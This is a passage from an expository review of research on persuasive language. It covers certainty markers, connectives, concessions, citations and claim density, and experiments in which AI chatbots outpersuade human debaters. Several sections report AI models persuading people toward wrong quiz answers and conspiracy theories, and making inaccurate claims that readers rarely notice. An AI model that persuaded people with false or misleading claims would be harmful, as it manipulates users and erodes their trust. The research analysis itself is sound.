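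The effect of intense language is hard to judge from existing texts because writers adjust intensity to their audience. In a 1969 study that Bradac and colleagues describe, people chose milder words when preparing a message for a hostile audience. Intense texts therefore tend to have friendlier readers, who are more likely to agree anyway.

### Claude's conviction in a quiz

Recent experiments with language models have revived the idea that strong wording persuades. For *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,242 people, of whom 888 took a ten-question quiz. Some quiz takers worked alone, and others chatted about each question with either a paid human persuader or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each question had two possible answers, and persuaders were randomly assigned to argue for the right or wrong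 one. The best quiz takers and the best human persuaders earned £10 bonuses.

When Claude argued for an answer, quiz takers chose it 67.5% of the time, compared with 59.9% for human persuaders. The gap was larger when the persuader had to argue for a wrong answer (45.7% against 35.4%) than for the right one (88.6% against 85.1%).

In a revised version of the paper, posted in 2026, Liu and colleagues looked for an explanation in the wording. They counted three kinds of marker in the chats:

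| Marker | Words on the list | Claude minus people, per 100 words |
|---|---|---|
| Maximizers | absolutely, completely, entirely, extremely, fully, perfectly, totally, ultimately | +0.15 |
| Boosters | very, so, too, much, well, right, really, highly, deeply, heavily, strongly, widely, largely, significantly, increasingly | −0.46 |
| Hedges | about 95 items, including maybe, probably, could and in my opinion | −0.60 |

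They then used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of a difference in outcome runs through some intermediate feature. The estimate is a product:

indirect effect = a × b = 0.15 × 10.40 ≈ 1.6 percentage points

Here *a* is how many more maximizers per 100 words Claude used than people did, and *b* is how much higher compliance was for each extra maximizer per 100 words. With unrounded figures, Liu and colleagues get 1.53 points, about a fifth of the 7.6-point gap. Boosters and hedges did not predict compliance, so neither accounted for any of the gap.

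Liu and colleagues suggest that Claude's advantage may come partly from its willingness to make extremely confident claims, but their figures give this only modest support. Claude wrote about 70 words per question, or 700 over the whole quiz, so an extra 0.15 maximizers per 100 words amounts to about one more maximizer per quiz.

Length may matter more than maximizers. In a model with all the features, the estimate was 4.8 points for length and 1.4 for maximizers. But the estimate for length was imprecise, with a 95% interval from −1.4 to 10.9 that includes zero, and only maximizers were statistically significant.

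In a follow-up experiment, the Chinese model DeepSeek v3 used even more maximizers than Claude but was less persuasive on the types of question they shared, with 62.6% compliance against Claude's 67.2%. The mediation analysis again linked maximizers to higher compliance, so something else about DeepSeek's messages may have made them less persuasive. However, the comparison with people is less reliable because the human persuaders came from the first experiment.

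### Problems with the word lists

Liu and colleagues doubt their booster list because "so", "right", "too", "much" and "well" have many uses besides amplification. In the conversations they publish, the list counts "right" as a booster when Claude tells a quiz taker that New Zealand is "down and to the right" of Australia, and "too" when Claude mentions that *The Scream* sold for a fortune "at auction too".

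The other lists also have gaps. Liu and colleagues give "definitely" as an example of a maximizer, but it is not on the list they used. In the four Claude conversations they print, Claude uses "definitely" five times and no listed maximizer. "I think" is missing from the hedge list, and "largely" is on both the hedge and booster lists. The analysis may therefore have missed much of the conviction it was meant to measure.

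The instructions in the prompt may also have affected the counts. Claude had a low rate of hedging, but it was told to be concise and casual and to leave out disclaimers, so it might hedge more without those instructions.

### What mediation analysis cannot establish

Liu and colleagues randomly assigned quiz takers to Claude or a person, so the difference in compliance is an effect of the persuader. They did not randomly assign the use of maximizers, so the figure for b is only a correlation between wording and success, subject to the same confounds as other comparisons of successful and failed texts. For example, a persuader who had thought of a convincing detail might also write more emphatically, and the detail could be what convinced the quiz taker. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that maximizers may stand in for features they did not measure.

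Timing is another problem, because a persuader can become emphatic after the other person has agreed. In one published chat, DeepSeek has to convince a quiz taker that Darwin's ship was not the *Beagle*. DeepSeek calls the *Beagle* story "totally made up" only after the quiz taker agrees. The word "totally" still counts as a maximizer in a successful conversation, even though it could not have caused the success.

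The effects of confidence may also change over time. Claude started about 13 points ahead of human persuaders and lost about one point with each question. When quiz takers stayed sure of the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one, they complied with it less afterwards (60.5% against 72.6%). Compliance with human persuaders did not fall in this way. This resembles the earlier finding that confident speakers lose more credibility when they turn out to be wrong, although Claude's messages also differed from people's in many other ways.

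### The same markers in political conversations

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested the same three markers. Their models used fewer maximizers, boosters and hedges than human persuaders did, and adjusting for all three did not reduce AI's persuasive advantage. The researchers attribute that advantage mainly to the amount of information the models provided.

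The two teams share two members, Luke Hewitt and Ben Tappin, but their experiments differed in almost every respect that might matter:

| | Liu and colleagues | Hackenburg and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | choose between two quiz answers | discuss a UK policy |
| Outcome | share of answers the persuader argued for | agreement on a 0–100 scale |
| AI | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 |
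| Instructions to the AI | be brief and casual | provide information |
| Typical AI text | 70 words per question | 294 words per reply |
| AI's maximizers, compared with people's | more | fewer |
| AI's boosters and hedges, compared with people's | fewer | fewer |

The two teams' results differ only on maximizers. Both teams found that AI used fewer boosters and hedges, and neither found that these explained its advantage. Hackenburg and colleagues' result does not show that maximizers fail to persuade. If AI uses fewer maximizers than people do, they cannot explain why AI does better, even if they are persuasive. If maximizers had been strongly persuasive, adjusting for them should have made AI's advantage look larger.

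The task plausibly explains the difference. Someone who is certain that Munch painted *The Scream* probably knows, so a quiz taker who doesn't know the answer can reasonably treat that confidence as evidence. Certainty about a policy mostly shows how strongly a person feels. In Oba and Berger's car experiment, too, the wording mattered only when the speaker was in a position to know.

Hackenburg and colleagues mostly used newer models, but they also gave them different instructions. A model that fills its replies with facts has less room for words like "absolutely", so the drop in maximizers may be due more to the prompt than to the model. The experiments also used different human persuaders, including champion debaters and professional canvassers, who may write more emphatically than quiz participants typing about 14 words per question.

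The counting method could also contribute. Suppose a debater writes one maximizer in a 54-word reply and a model writes three in a 294-word reply. The debater's density is higher, at 1.9 per 100 words compared with 1.0, but the model's reader sees three times as many maximizers. If readers respond to the number of emphatic words they read, dividing by length could hide part of the effect.

The task and the instructions seem more likely explanations than the age of the models, but no experiment has varied these factors separately. A better test would use one model for both tasks and randomly add or remove maximizers before readers saw the messages. At the rate Claude used maximizers in the quiz, this would change very few words in each conversation, so the experiment would need a very large number of participants or a chatbot that used maximizers much more often.

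## Connectives, cohesion and concessions

Linguists usually sort connectives by the relation they state:

| Relation | Connectives | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | and, also, moreover | The shot is free, and it takes a minute |
| Causal | because, so, therefore | The shot is free because the county pays |
| Contrastive | but, however, although | The shot is free, but the clinic is far away |
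| Temporal | then, after, meanwhile | The nurse checks your name, then gives you the shot |

Some connectives belong in more than one row. "While" is temporal in "sit down while you wait" and contrastive in "while the shot is free, the parking is not". A single density for all connectives also doesn't separate narrative from argument, since a story full of "and then" can score as high as an argument full of "because".

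### What "because" adds

Two sentences can stand in a relation that no word states. Compare:

> The clinic is quiet on Mondays. The market is closed.
>
> The clinic is quiet on Mondays because the market is closed.

Some readers of the first version will guess that market shoppers usually drop in at the clinic. Others will think the writer is just listing what happens on Mondays. Adding "because" rules out the second reading. It also commits the writer to the claim that the closed market is the cause. A reader can dispute that claim while accepting both facts.

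In other cases the connective adds very little. Almost everyone who reads "The clinic is shut. The boiler broke." will infer the "because". A connective adds more when the relation is harder to guess, which depends on what the reader already knows.

Connectives and repeated words are two sources of cohesion, the cues in a text that help readers link its parts. *Linguistic Features of Writing Quality* distinguishes cohesion, which is in the text, from coherence, which is the sense a reader makes of it. The paper includes a four-sentence example from Witte and Faigley. It describes a quarterback throwing a ball, then mentions that balls are used in many sports and that most balls are spheres but a football is not, then describes a player leaping to catch the ball. The word "ball" links all four sentences, but the middle two make the passage less coherent.

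### Computing cohesion

Programs usually measure cohesion by counting shared words. SoLET Lab's *TAACO*, a tool for analysing text cohesion, compares neighbouring sentences to measure local cohesion and larger chunks, usually paragraphs, to measure global cohesion. It compares lemmas, or dictionary forms, so "shot" matches "shots". Take two sentences:

> The clinic offers free flu shots.
>
> Flu shots protect older patients.

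Without "the", the first sentence has the lemmas *clinic, offer, free, flu* and *shot*, and the second has *flu, shot, protect, old* and *patient*. They share two. Dividing the number of shared lemmas by the number of different lemmas in the second sentence gives 2 ÷ 5 = 0.40. Jaccard similarity, which divides by the number of different lemmas in the pair, gives 2 ÷ 8 = 0.25. Scores from programs that divide differently are not comparable. To score a whole text, a program can average the scores for every pair of neighbouring sentences.

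If the writer changes "Flu shots" to "Vaccines" in the second sentence, the overlap falls to zero, although anyone who knows that a flu shot is a vaccine will understand the text just as well. Many of TAACO's measures use sets of synonyms, which catches some cases like this. However, no measure of shared words can show whether the second sentence supports the first, contradicts it or changes the subject.

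### Does easier reading persuade?

Connectives and repeated words show readers how the parts of a text fit together, which leaves them more attention for the argument. This extra attention should make good arguments more persuasive and bad ones less so, according to the elaboration likelihood model.

But readers do not always reward text that is easy to follow. For *Linguistic Features of Writing Quality*, five writing tutors graded 120 argumentative essays by first-year students at Mississippi State University. Twenty-six measures of cohesion, including thirteen for connectives, failed to predict the grades. The tutors rewarded harder wording instead. Highly rated essays had rarer words and an average of 4.9 words before the main verb, compared with 4.1 in the others.

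The researchers suggest that the tutors knew the topics well enough to understand the essays without cues. The comparison between good and bad essays also used only 80 of the 120, so it could easily have missed a modest difference.

Writers' skill is another confound. *Say more and be more coherent* (Crossley and McNamara, 2016) reviews earlier research which found that students start using fewer explicit cues around the eighth grade, and that weaker college writers repeat more words. An essay full of "therefore" may get a low mark because the people who use the word most are generally weaker writers.

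Crossley and McNamara got around this by changing the cohesion of the same essays. Thirty-five students each wrote two persuasive essays in 25 minutes apiece, then had 15 minutes to add at least two paragraphs to each. An expert edited both the short and the extended versions, repeating key words across sentences and paragraphs and replacing vague references, so that "This is important" might become "Showering is important". Experienced composition teachers, who did not know which version they had, rated the resulting 280 essays from 1 to 6:

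| Version | Quality | Coherence |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.47 | 3.47 |
| Added cohesion | 2.81 | 3.85 |
| Added content | 2.91 | 3.71 |
| Both | 3.02 | 3.88 |

The expert's cohesion edits raised the quality rating of the original essays by about a third of a point. For essays that the students had already extended, the gain was 0.11 and not statistically significant. This is good evidence that the edits caused the higher ratings, but the expert added no connectives, so the study didn't test the effect of words like "because" or "however". It also didn't test the effect of repeating words separately from that of clarifying references. The teachers rated the quality of the essays and did not report whether the essays had changed their minds.

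Across all the versions, overlap between paragraphs correlated with quality (0.49) much more strongly than overlap between sentences did (0.12). Crossley and McNamara take this as a sign that global cohesion matters more than local cohesion. Length may be part of the explanation. Adding content alone raised paragraph overlap from about 0.18 to 0.22, presumably because longer essays have more chances to repeat a word. The expert's edits to the original essays raised it less.

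### When a connective gives the writer away

In *Coherence Marking, Comprehension and Persuasion*, a dissertation with six experiments, Kamalski (2007) uses a line from a 1914 Ford advertisement, "Buy it because it's a better car," to distinguish objective from subjective relations. An objective relation holds in the world, as in "the clinic shut because the boiler broke". A subjective relation is one the writer constructs, typically between a claim and a reason for it, as in "the clinic must be shut, because the lights are off". Here the lights being off is the writer's reason for thinking the clinic is shut, not the cause of its shutting.

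Kamalski found that marking objective relations can make a text more persuasive, whereas marking subjective ones can have a forewarning effect, in which readers notice that someone is trying to influence them and start to resist. This is a direct objection to the idea that connectives persuade by making a text easier to follow, since a "because" that clarifies an argument also makes it obvious that the writer is arguing.

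Part of the evidence comes from self-paced reading, in which people press a key to see each new piece of text and the time between presses indicates how hard each piece was to process. *Processing and understanding discourse relations and connectives* points out that this makes reading less natural, because readers cannot go back. In Kamalski's experiment, people read the last segment faster with an objective connective than with no connective. Subjective connectives did not have this effect, but they did make people respond faster to statements about the writer's intentions, as if readers already had those intentions in mind.

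In a 2008 article, Kamalski, Lentz, Sanders and Zwaan reported an experiment in which texts with subjective connectives were less persuasive than texts with objective ones. Readers also saw a stronger intent to persuade in the texts with subjective connectives. But these texts were no less persuasive than texts with almost no connectives, so the experiment does not show that adding subjective connectives makes a text less persuasive. A second experiment supports that claim, since its short texts were less convincing with a subjective connective than without one.

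*Processing marked subjective relations* (Saskia de Leeuw, 2007) reports an experiment that tracked readers' eye movements, which let them reread as they normally would. Objective connectives such as the Dutch *daardoor* ("as a result") again sped up reading, but subjective ones such as *dus* ("so") did not. Readers of the subjective versions were again more aware that the writer wanted to persuade them, yet those versions persuaded them more than the same texts without the connectives.

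The experiments consistently show that a subjective connective exposes the writer's intent, but their results conflict on whether readers mind. The benefit of a clearer argument may sometimes outweigh readers' resistance to being persuaded. The type of text probably matters too. Readers already know that Ford wants to sell cars, whether or not its advertisement uses "because", but a "therefore" in a leaflet that had seemed purely informative could surprise them.

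Kamalski found that explicit coherence markers, such as connectives, help readers who know little about a topic, while readers who know more understand an implicit text better, probably because filling the gaps makes them think. In *Coherence Marking, Prior Knowledge, and Comprehension of Informative and Persuasive Texts*, Lentz, Sanders and Kamalski (2008) argue that this interaction occurs in informative texts but not in persuasive ones. A program would therefore have better grounds for adapting connectives to the reader's knowledge when generating informative text than when generating persuasive text.

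### Conceding a point

Contrastive connectives often introduce a concession, in which the writer grants one point and then makes another that supports the opposite conclusion. In "The clinic is far away, but the shot is free", the writer grants a reason to stay at home and then gives a reason to go. If the two clauses are swapped, the words and the connective density stay the same, but most readers would take "The shot is free, but the clinic is far away" as advice to stay at home.

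Writers on rhetoric have recommended concessions since Roman times, arguing that they make a speaker look fair and a position easier to defend. Concessions may also make disagreement less insulting. Musi, Ghosh and Muresan (2018) tested this advice in *ChangeMyView Through Concessions*, using Tan and colleagues' pairs of winning and losing comments from ChangeMyView.

They counted a concession only if it had three steps: one person makes a point, another acknowledges that it is valid, and the second person then makes a potentially contrasting point. "You are right about the cost, but" qualifies if the other person has complained about the cost. The rule excludes "Of course, some people dislike needles, but" when nobody in the discussion has mentioned needles. It also excludes "Although it is December, there is no snow", which has the form of a concession but reports a surprising fact without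 arguing for anything.

The connectives "but", "though", "however" and "while" made up 85% of the possible markers of concession in the data. An expert labelled 980 passages containing one of them and found only 229 concessions of the right kind, so relying on these words alone would have been wrong about three times in four. Five crowd workers labelled each of another 2,440 passages, divided into two samples, and the expert settled the votes that split three to two. Agreement among the workers was low, at 0.31 and 0.22 for the two samples, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

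| Sample | Concessions in winning comments | Concessions in losing comments |
|---|---|---|
| Expert, 980 passages | 99 | 130 |
| Crowd, 1,220 passages | 78 | 101 |
| Crowd, 1,220 passages | 85 | 83 |

Musi and colleagues conclude that concessions are about equally likely in winning and losing arguments. They found a significant difference only in the first crowd sample, where they report fewer concessions in the winning comments. Even that difference may not mean much, because winning comments contain 44% of the concessions in that sample and about 42% of the roughly 13,000 uses of the four connectives in the whole dataset. Across all three samples, winning comments contain 45% of the concessions.

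The study measures how often a "but" is part of a concession. It does not compare comments with and without concessions, which would be closer to what a persuader would want to know. It also treats all concessions alike, whether the writer then rebuts the conceded point or changes the subject.

Musi and colleagues also trained a program to find concessions in the rest of the data. It marked more passages as concessions in winning comments (1,112) than in losing ones (795), but they warn against relying on its counts. In the test sample, only 38% of the passages it marked were actually concessions.

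Their explanation is that the forum expects everyone to be charitable. If every challenger begins with "I see your point, but", the phrase becomes a formality, and the poster can't use it to judge who is being reasonable. This is plausible, and it implies that concessions should work better where people are ruder. Musi and colleagues also ran their program on comments from Yahoo News, where it marked 49% of the comments that experts had labelled persuasive and 33% of the others. But the experts gave that label to any comment that contained persuasive language or showed an intent to persuade. The result therefore suggests that people recognise a concession as an attempt to persuade, but we don't know whether the attempts succeeded.

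### Answering the point

Research on two-sided messages, which mention the opposing case, suggests that the reply to an opposing argument matters more than the concession. In Daniel O'Keefe's 1999 meta-analysis, two-sided messages tended to be more persuasive than one-sided ones when they refuted the opposing arguments, and less persuasive when they mentioned those arguments without refuting them.

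Wolfe, Britt and Butler (2009), whose work Musi and colleagues describe, found that students agreed more with texts that presented and rebutted the other side's arguments, and thought better of both the text and its author. Putting a concession before the rebuttal did not make the argument seem any better. But these students were outside the dispute, and someone whose own opinion is under attack may care more about a polite concession.

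The difference between refuting an objection and outweighing it is easy to miss in a word count:

> The clinic is far away, but the shot is free.
>
> The clinic is far away, but the county runs a free bus to it.

Both sentences concede the distance, but only the second deals with it. A reader without a car has no more reason to trust the first than a message that never mentions the distance.

### Which relations to mark

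A program that writes persuasive text must identify how two statements are related before it can choose a connective. Joining two unrelated facts with "because" makes a false claim, and a misplaced "but" can reverse the recommendation.

Connectives are most useful for marking real-world causes and effects that a newcomer would not guess. If a message to new residents mentions a quiet clinic and a closed market, the writer should probably state that one explains the other. The evidence conflicts on whether to mark the link between a reason and a recommendation. "Get your shot this week. Protection takes about two weeks to build up" is easy to follow without a "because", so a cautious designer could leave it out, or send each version to half the readers and compare the results. Repeating "the clinic" instead of using a vague "this" seems safe and should help most in a short message.

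To use concessions, the program needs information about the reader's objections and any answers to them. If a reader has complained about the distance and there is a bus, the message should mention both. The ChangeMyView data don't support opening every reply with "you make a good point, but". If there is no bus, O'Keefe's result suggests that leaving out the distance would persuade more people, though this advantage may disappear once they look up the address.

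## Evidence words and factual claims

A writer can use "because" to link a recommendation to a reason, but the reader may still doubt that the reason is true. Writers can respond with three devices that feature lists tend not to distinguish. An evidence word, such as "according to", signals that a statement has a source. A citation, such as a link, shows the reader where to find the source. A checkable claim is specific enough for somebody to find out whether it is true.

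Each can appear without the others:

| Sentence | Evidence word | Citation | Checkable claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| By all accounts, the clinic is wonderful. | yes | no | no |
| The clinic is wonderful (link to its website). | no | yes | no |
| The clinic gave 412 flu shots last week. | no | no | yes |
| According to the county's report (link), the clinic gave 412 flu shots last week. | yes | yes | yes |

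A program that counts evidence words finds one in "By all accounts, the clinic is wonderful" and none in the sentence about 412 flu shots, even though the second sentence gives the reader far more evidence.

An evidence word can also change which claim a reader would have to check. "Flu was common last winter" is true if many people caught flu. "According to the mayor, flu was common last winter" is true if the mayor said so, even if the mayor was wrong. A writer who doubts a claim can therefore use "according to" much like a hedge.

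### Naming the source

*Argumentation Explicitness And Persuasive Effect* (1998) is a meta-analysis of experiments in which one message named its sources and another gave the same information without naming them. In 13 comparisons where nothing else differed, naming the sources made the message slightly more persuasive. The average correlation was 0.073 (95% interval 0.018 to 0.128), roughly the difference between 46.3% and 53.7% of readers agreeing. The effect on the writer's credibility was larger (0.169), but only four comparisons measured it.

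Ten other comparisons changed both the sources and some other property of the message. Their average effect on persuasion, 0.050, was not reliably different from zero. Researchers had called all of these changes "evidence", and Kellermann complained in 1980 that they had not defined the term carefully. An older finding that "evidence persuades" may therefore reflect the effect of naming a source, adding facts, or both.

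Most of these experiments named sources that readers would probably respect. The few that used poor sources had conflicting results. In one, citing them seemed to make the message less persuasive than citing nobody, while in another it made the message more persuasive. The meta-analysis also doesn't establish how a bare "studies show" affects persuasion, because the messages it covers identified their sources.

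### Citations that few people check

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, added citations to a chatbot's answers without changing the wording. 303 people each asked ten questions and rated how much they trusted the answers, which were at most three sentences long. Each answer had zero, one or five citations, depending on the group. The citations linked either to relevant web pages or to pages the software had found for someone else's question.

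People trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, even when the citations were random, though relevant citations raised trust more. Five citations raised trust no more than one did. People checked the citations in fewer than 10% of the answers that had any, even though moving the mouse over a number showed the web address. When they checked random citations, their average trust was 7.55 out of 10, no higher than the 7.73 for answers with no citations.

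The main comparison of zero, one and five citations treats about 3,000 ratings as independent, although each person gave ten, so it probably overstates how certain the result is. People can also trust an answer without changing their minds because of it.

In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected about 12,000 votes from people who compared two answers written by AI systems with web search. Answers with more citations tended to win. For about 800 conversations, a language model checked whether each cited page supported the claim beside it. Irrelevant citations were almost as strongly associated with winning as supporting ones (coefficients of 0.273 and 0.285 in a statistical model that predicts votes, where zero would mean no association). Length may explain some of these correlations, since users also preferred longer answers.

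Users of a similar platform for questions about scientific literature seem harder to impress with citations. *SciArena* (2025) reports that they clearly preferred citations that were relevant and supported the text. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026), a later analysis of votes from the platform, found that an answer with one standard deviation more citations than its rival was 3.5 percentage points less likely to win. This may be because people who ask about research papers are better at telling when a citation is padding. That would also be a reason not to assume that the links in winning replies on ChangeMyView changed people's minds.

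### Statistics and stories

Writers can also choose what kind of fact to offer, such as a statistic ("Flu put 300 people in the county hospital last winter") or an anecdote ("Flu put my neighbour in hospital for nine days"). Both claims can be checked in principle, but few readers could check the one about the neighbour.

*The differential impact of statistical and narrative evidence* (2015), a meta-analysis about health campaigns, found that statistics influenced beliefs and attitudes more than stories did, whereas stories had more influence on what people intended to do. The suggested explanation is that statistics, beliefs and attitudes mainly involve thinking, while stories and intentions have more to do with feeling.

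Choi, Chen and Guo (2025), in *Narrative Versus Statistical Evidence in Environmental Persuasion*, found a similar pattern for intentions. Stories increased people's intention to act and their sense of risk. The effect of statistics on attitudes depended on the message and was stronger when the figures were local. If this result carries over to health, a program that writes to county residents about flu would do better with county figures than national ones.

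### AI against laypeople, canvassers and debaters

Hackenburg and colleagues found that certainty markers did not explain AI's persuasive advantage, and looked instead at how many facts a persuader supplies. They ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 text conversations and 6,923 persuadees. Three measured opinions and the fourth measured donations.

In the opinion experiments, people rated their agreement with a UK policy from 0 to 100, held a conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. Software randomly matched them with a human persuader, an AI persuader or an AI that chatted about a non-political topic. The researchers did not tell people whether their partner was human. They instructed the AI persuaders to provide information, the strategy that had done best in an earlier comparison of prompts.

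| Human persuaders | Effect in points | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 randomly recruited laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 laypeople selected through a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The effects are relative to the non-political chat. The canvassers had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the policies, did about eight hours of paid research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. No individual layperson or debater had an estimated effect as large as AI's average.

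In 71% of the human conversations, persuaders said they had relied more on stories, the other person's values or open questions than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-led ones, and AI's lead over them was 6.0 points. However, the persuaders chose their own approach, so the comparison between approaches was not randomised.

Hackenburg and colleagues then tried to close the gap between the debaters and the AI, partly by giving 43 of the debaters two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. The tool let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. Afterwards the debaters wrote longer messages with more facts, but they became only 1.0 point more persuasive, which could have been chance, and the AI still led them by 4.1 points.

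The other approach was to slow the AI down. Debaters had written about 54 words per reply and taken 95 seconds, whereas AI wrote 294 words in less than a second. The constrained version of the AI waited about 92 seconds and averaged 55 words. Because the models did not follow length instructions exactly, the researchers reset the target each day:

next target = (E − p × M) / (1 − p)

Here E is the debaters' average length, M is the model's average so far, and p is the share of the planned data already collected. If the debaters averaged 51 words and a model had averaged 60 over the first 40% of the data, its next target would be (51 − 0.4 × 60) / 0.6 = 45 words. The lengths therefore matched over the whole experiment but not message by message.

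With these limits, AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The difference was 0.0 points, with a 95% interval from −1.7 to 1.6.

### Counting the claims

The researchers' explanation is claim density, which they define as the total number of fact-checkable claims in a conversation, regardless of its length. An automated system extracted the claims and looked them up on the web. The unconstrained AI made about 37 claims per conversation and the constrained AI about 12.

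Across 13 conditions, each a group of human persuaders or a version of the AI, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive impact (R² = 0.89). The analysis counted claims on a logarithmic scale, so going from 5 to 10 counts as much as going from 20 to 40. Claims predicted impact better than words did. When the researchers adjusted for the number of claims in each conversation, the difference between AI and people was no longer clear.

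People's ratings of the AI support the same conclusion. Constraining the AI lowered their ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned by about 12 points each on a 100-point scale. Ratings of how well it understood them and how much they enjoyed the conversation fell by about half as much.

This is good evidence that something about the volume of text affects persuasion, but weaker evidence that the claims themselves persuade people. The 13 data points are averages, which usually correlate more strongly than individual conversations do. Only four of them represent groups of people, and those groups differ in skill and preparation as well as in claims.

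The constraint changed both message length and response time. A shorter message has less room for explanation as well as facts, and a wait of a minute and a half may make people lose interest. An experiment that limited only length or only speed could separate these effects.

Constraining the AI did not make the conversations equal either. The constrained AI averaged 6.4 replies per conversation and the coached debaters 4.7. Coaching had also raised the debaters' claims by 1.6 per conversation, or 54%, which implies an increase from about 3.0 to 4.6. Multiplying the average number of replies by their average length gives a rough comparison:

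| | Words per conversation | Claims per conversation | Claims per 100 words | Impact compared with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 1,900 | 37 | 1.9 | – |
| Constrained AI | 350 | 12 | 3.4 | −4.2 |
| Coached debaters | 280 | 4.6 | 1.7 | −4.1 |

The constrained AI made the most claims per 100 words but was much less persuasive than the unconstrained AI, so the result does not support the advice to use more facts per sentence.

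It also made more than twice as many claims as the coached debaters without persuading people any more. Going from 12 claims to 37 went with a gain of 4.2 points. If the same logarithmic relationship held lower down, going from 4.6 to 12 should have added:

4.2 × ln(12 / 4.6) / ln(37 / 12) ≈ 3.6 points

The actual difference was zero, and 3.6 is well outside the interval. The debaters must have made each claim more persuasive or persuaded people with something that a count of claims doesn't measure, such as the reasoning that connects them.

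Hackenburg and colleagues do not settle why messages with more claims tend to be more persuasive. Each claim might add a little, or a long list might be more likely to include the one fact that matters to a particular reader. Readers might also take the number of claims as a sign that the case is strong, which would be a cue in the elaboration likelihood model. If one well-chosen fact accounts for most of the effect, a program could ask readers what worries them and write 50 words instead of 1,900.

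Experiments on conspiracy theories give more direct evidence that facts matter. In *Just the facts*, 1,297 people discussed a conspiracy theory with GPT-4 under eight conditions. The model still reduced belief when it was concise, and when it offered facts without otherwise trying to persuade. It had no effect when told to persuade people without using counterevidence. That instruction may have changed more than the use of facts, since the model had to fill its replies with something else.

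The speaker's apparent identity seems to matter less in these conversations. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* reports no evidence that the AI became less persuasive when the researchers presented it as a human expert.

### False claims

Claims do not have to be true to persuade. Hackenburg and colleagues found that accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with persuasive impact, and that inaccurate ones were just as likely to leave people feeling that they had learned a lot. The number of accurate claims also predicted impact less well than the number of all claims (R² of 0.75 instead of 0.89), though with only 13 conditions, this difference is weak evidence on its own.

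People rarely noticed when a persuader's claims were inaccurate. The share of inaccurate claims had a correlation of only 0.05 with people's sense that their partner had lied or made things up. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*. Their 320 participants followed an AI's predictions more often when it explained them in prose, whether the predictions were right or wrong.

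Instructions to a model can filter out false claims that readers may not. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked people to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. GPT-4o then argued for or against it. In one study the model was free to lie, and in another the researchers told it to use only accurate and truthful arguments.

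| | Free to lie | Told to be accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in belief when arguing for the theory | 11.9 points | 4.6 points |
| Decrease in belief when arguing against it | 12.9 points | 11.0 points |
| False claims when arguing for the theory | 22.8% | 5.9% |

The instruction cut the model's ability to promote conspiracy theories by almost two-thirds and made no significant difference to its ability to debunk them. The number of relevant factual claims changed little, averaging 12.6 per conversation in the first study and 12.0 in the second, so it would not have predicted this result. About nine in ten of the theories were false, so a model that had to tell the truth had less material to support them.

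Part of the drop occurred because the model told to be accurate made little attempt to promote the theory in about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to. In those conversations, it often ended up arguing against the theory as it laid out the facts. In the rest, it kept 64% of the effect it had when it was allowed to lie. Costello and colleagues attribute much of this remaining effect to true statements that mislead through selection or missing context. For example, "three people fell ill the day after their flu shot" could be accurate in a county that gave 20,000 shots, so a program that checked each claim separately would not flag it.

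### Five to ten months later

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again, and 2,782 people from the opinion experiments rated the same policies. In the conversations this follow-up covered, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, no longer distinguishable from zero.

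Most of the effect had gone by the follow-up, so its persistence is weaker evidence that participants were not just telling researchers what they wanted to hear. AI kept at least as large a share of its effect as human persuaders did. The researchers had reason to expect AI's effect to fade faster, because long, instant replies leave little time to think of objections, and opinions formed with less thought tend not to last. They preregistered the original experiments but not the follow-up.

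### From opinions to donations

Facts may be better than other kinds of persuasion at changing opinions, but no better at getting people to act. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, measured both effects using real petitions on subjects such as facial recognition and the treatment of pigs. In the first of two experiments, prompting the AI to provide information about the issue raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for a mixture of other persuasive prompts. But it raised the share of people who signed by about 12 percentage points, compared with about 13 for the other prompts.

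The second experiment compared eight strategies. Giving people information about the issue increased signing the least, by 16.2 points, and combining all the strategies increased it the most, by 23.7. Across strategies, how much people said they had learned was closely related to the change in their opinions but not to whether they signed. One reason may be that the AI mostly changed the opinions of people who did not already support a petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who did.

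The donation experiment in the larger project therefore used a different kind of fact. Hackenburg and colleagues instructed Claude Opus 4.6 to explain what individual donations to Save the Children achieve. They compared it with 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, which had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. After the conversation, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus.

Compared with people who had chatted about something else, those who talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more and those who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more. The AI persuaded more people to give something, and those who gave donated larger amounts.

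This shows that AI's advantage can extend to behaviour, at least when the sum is small and the conversation is typed. The AI had only one set of instructions, so the result doesn't show that facts about impact caused the donations. People also rated the AI above the canvassers on all seven persuasive approaches the researchers asked about, including emotion and planning, but this may simply be because they felt convinced. When the researchers offered the same people a new £1 about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

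## Politeness markers, emotional words and moral appeals

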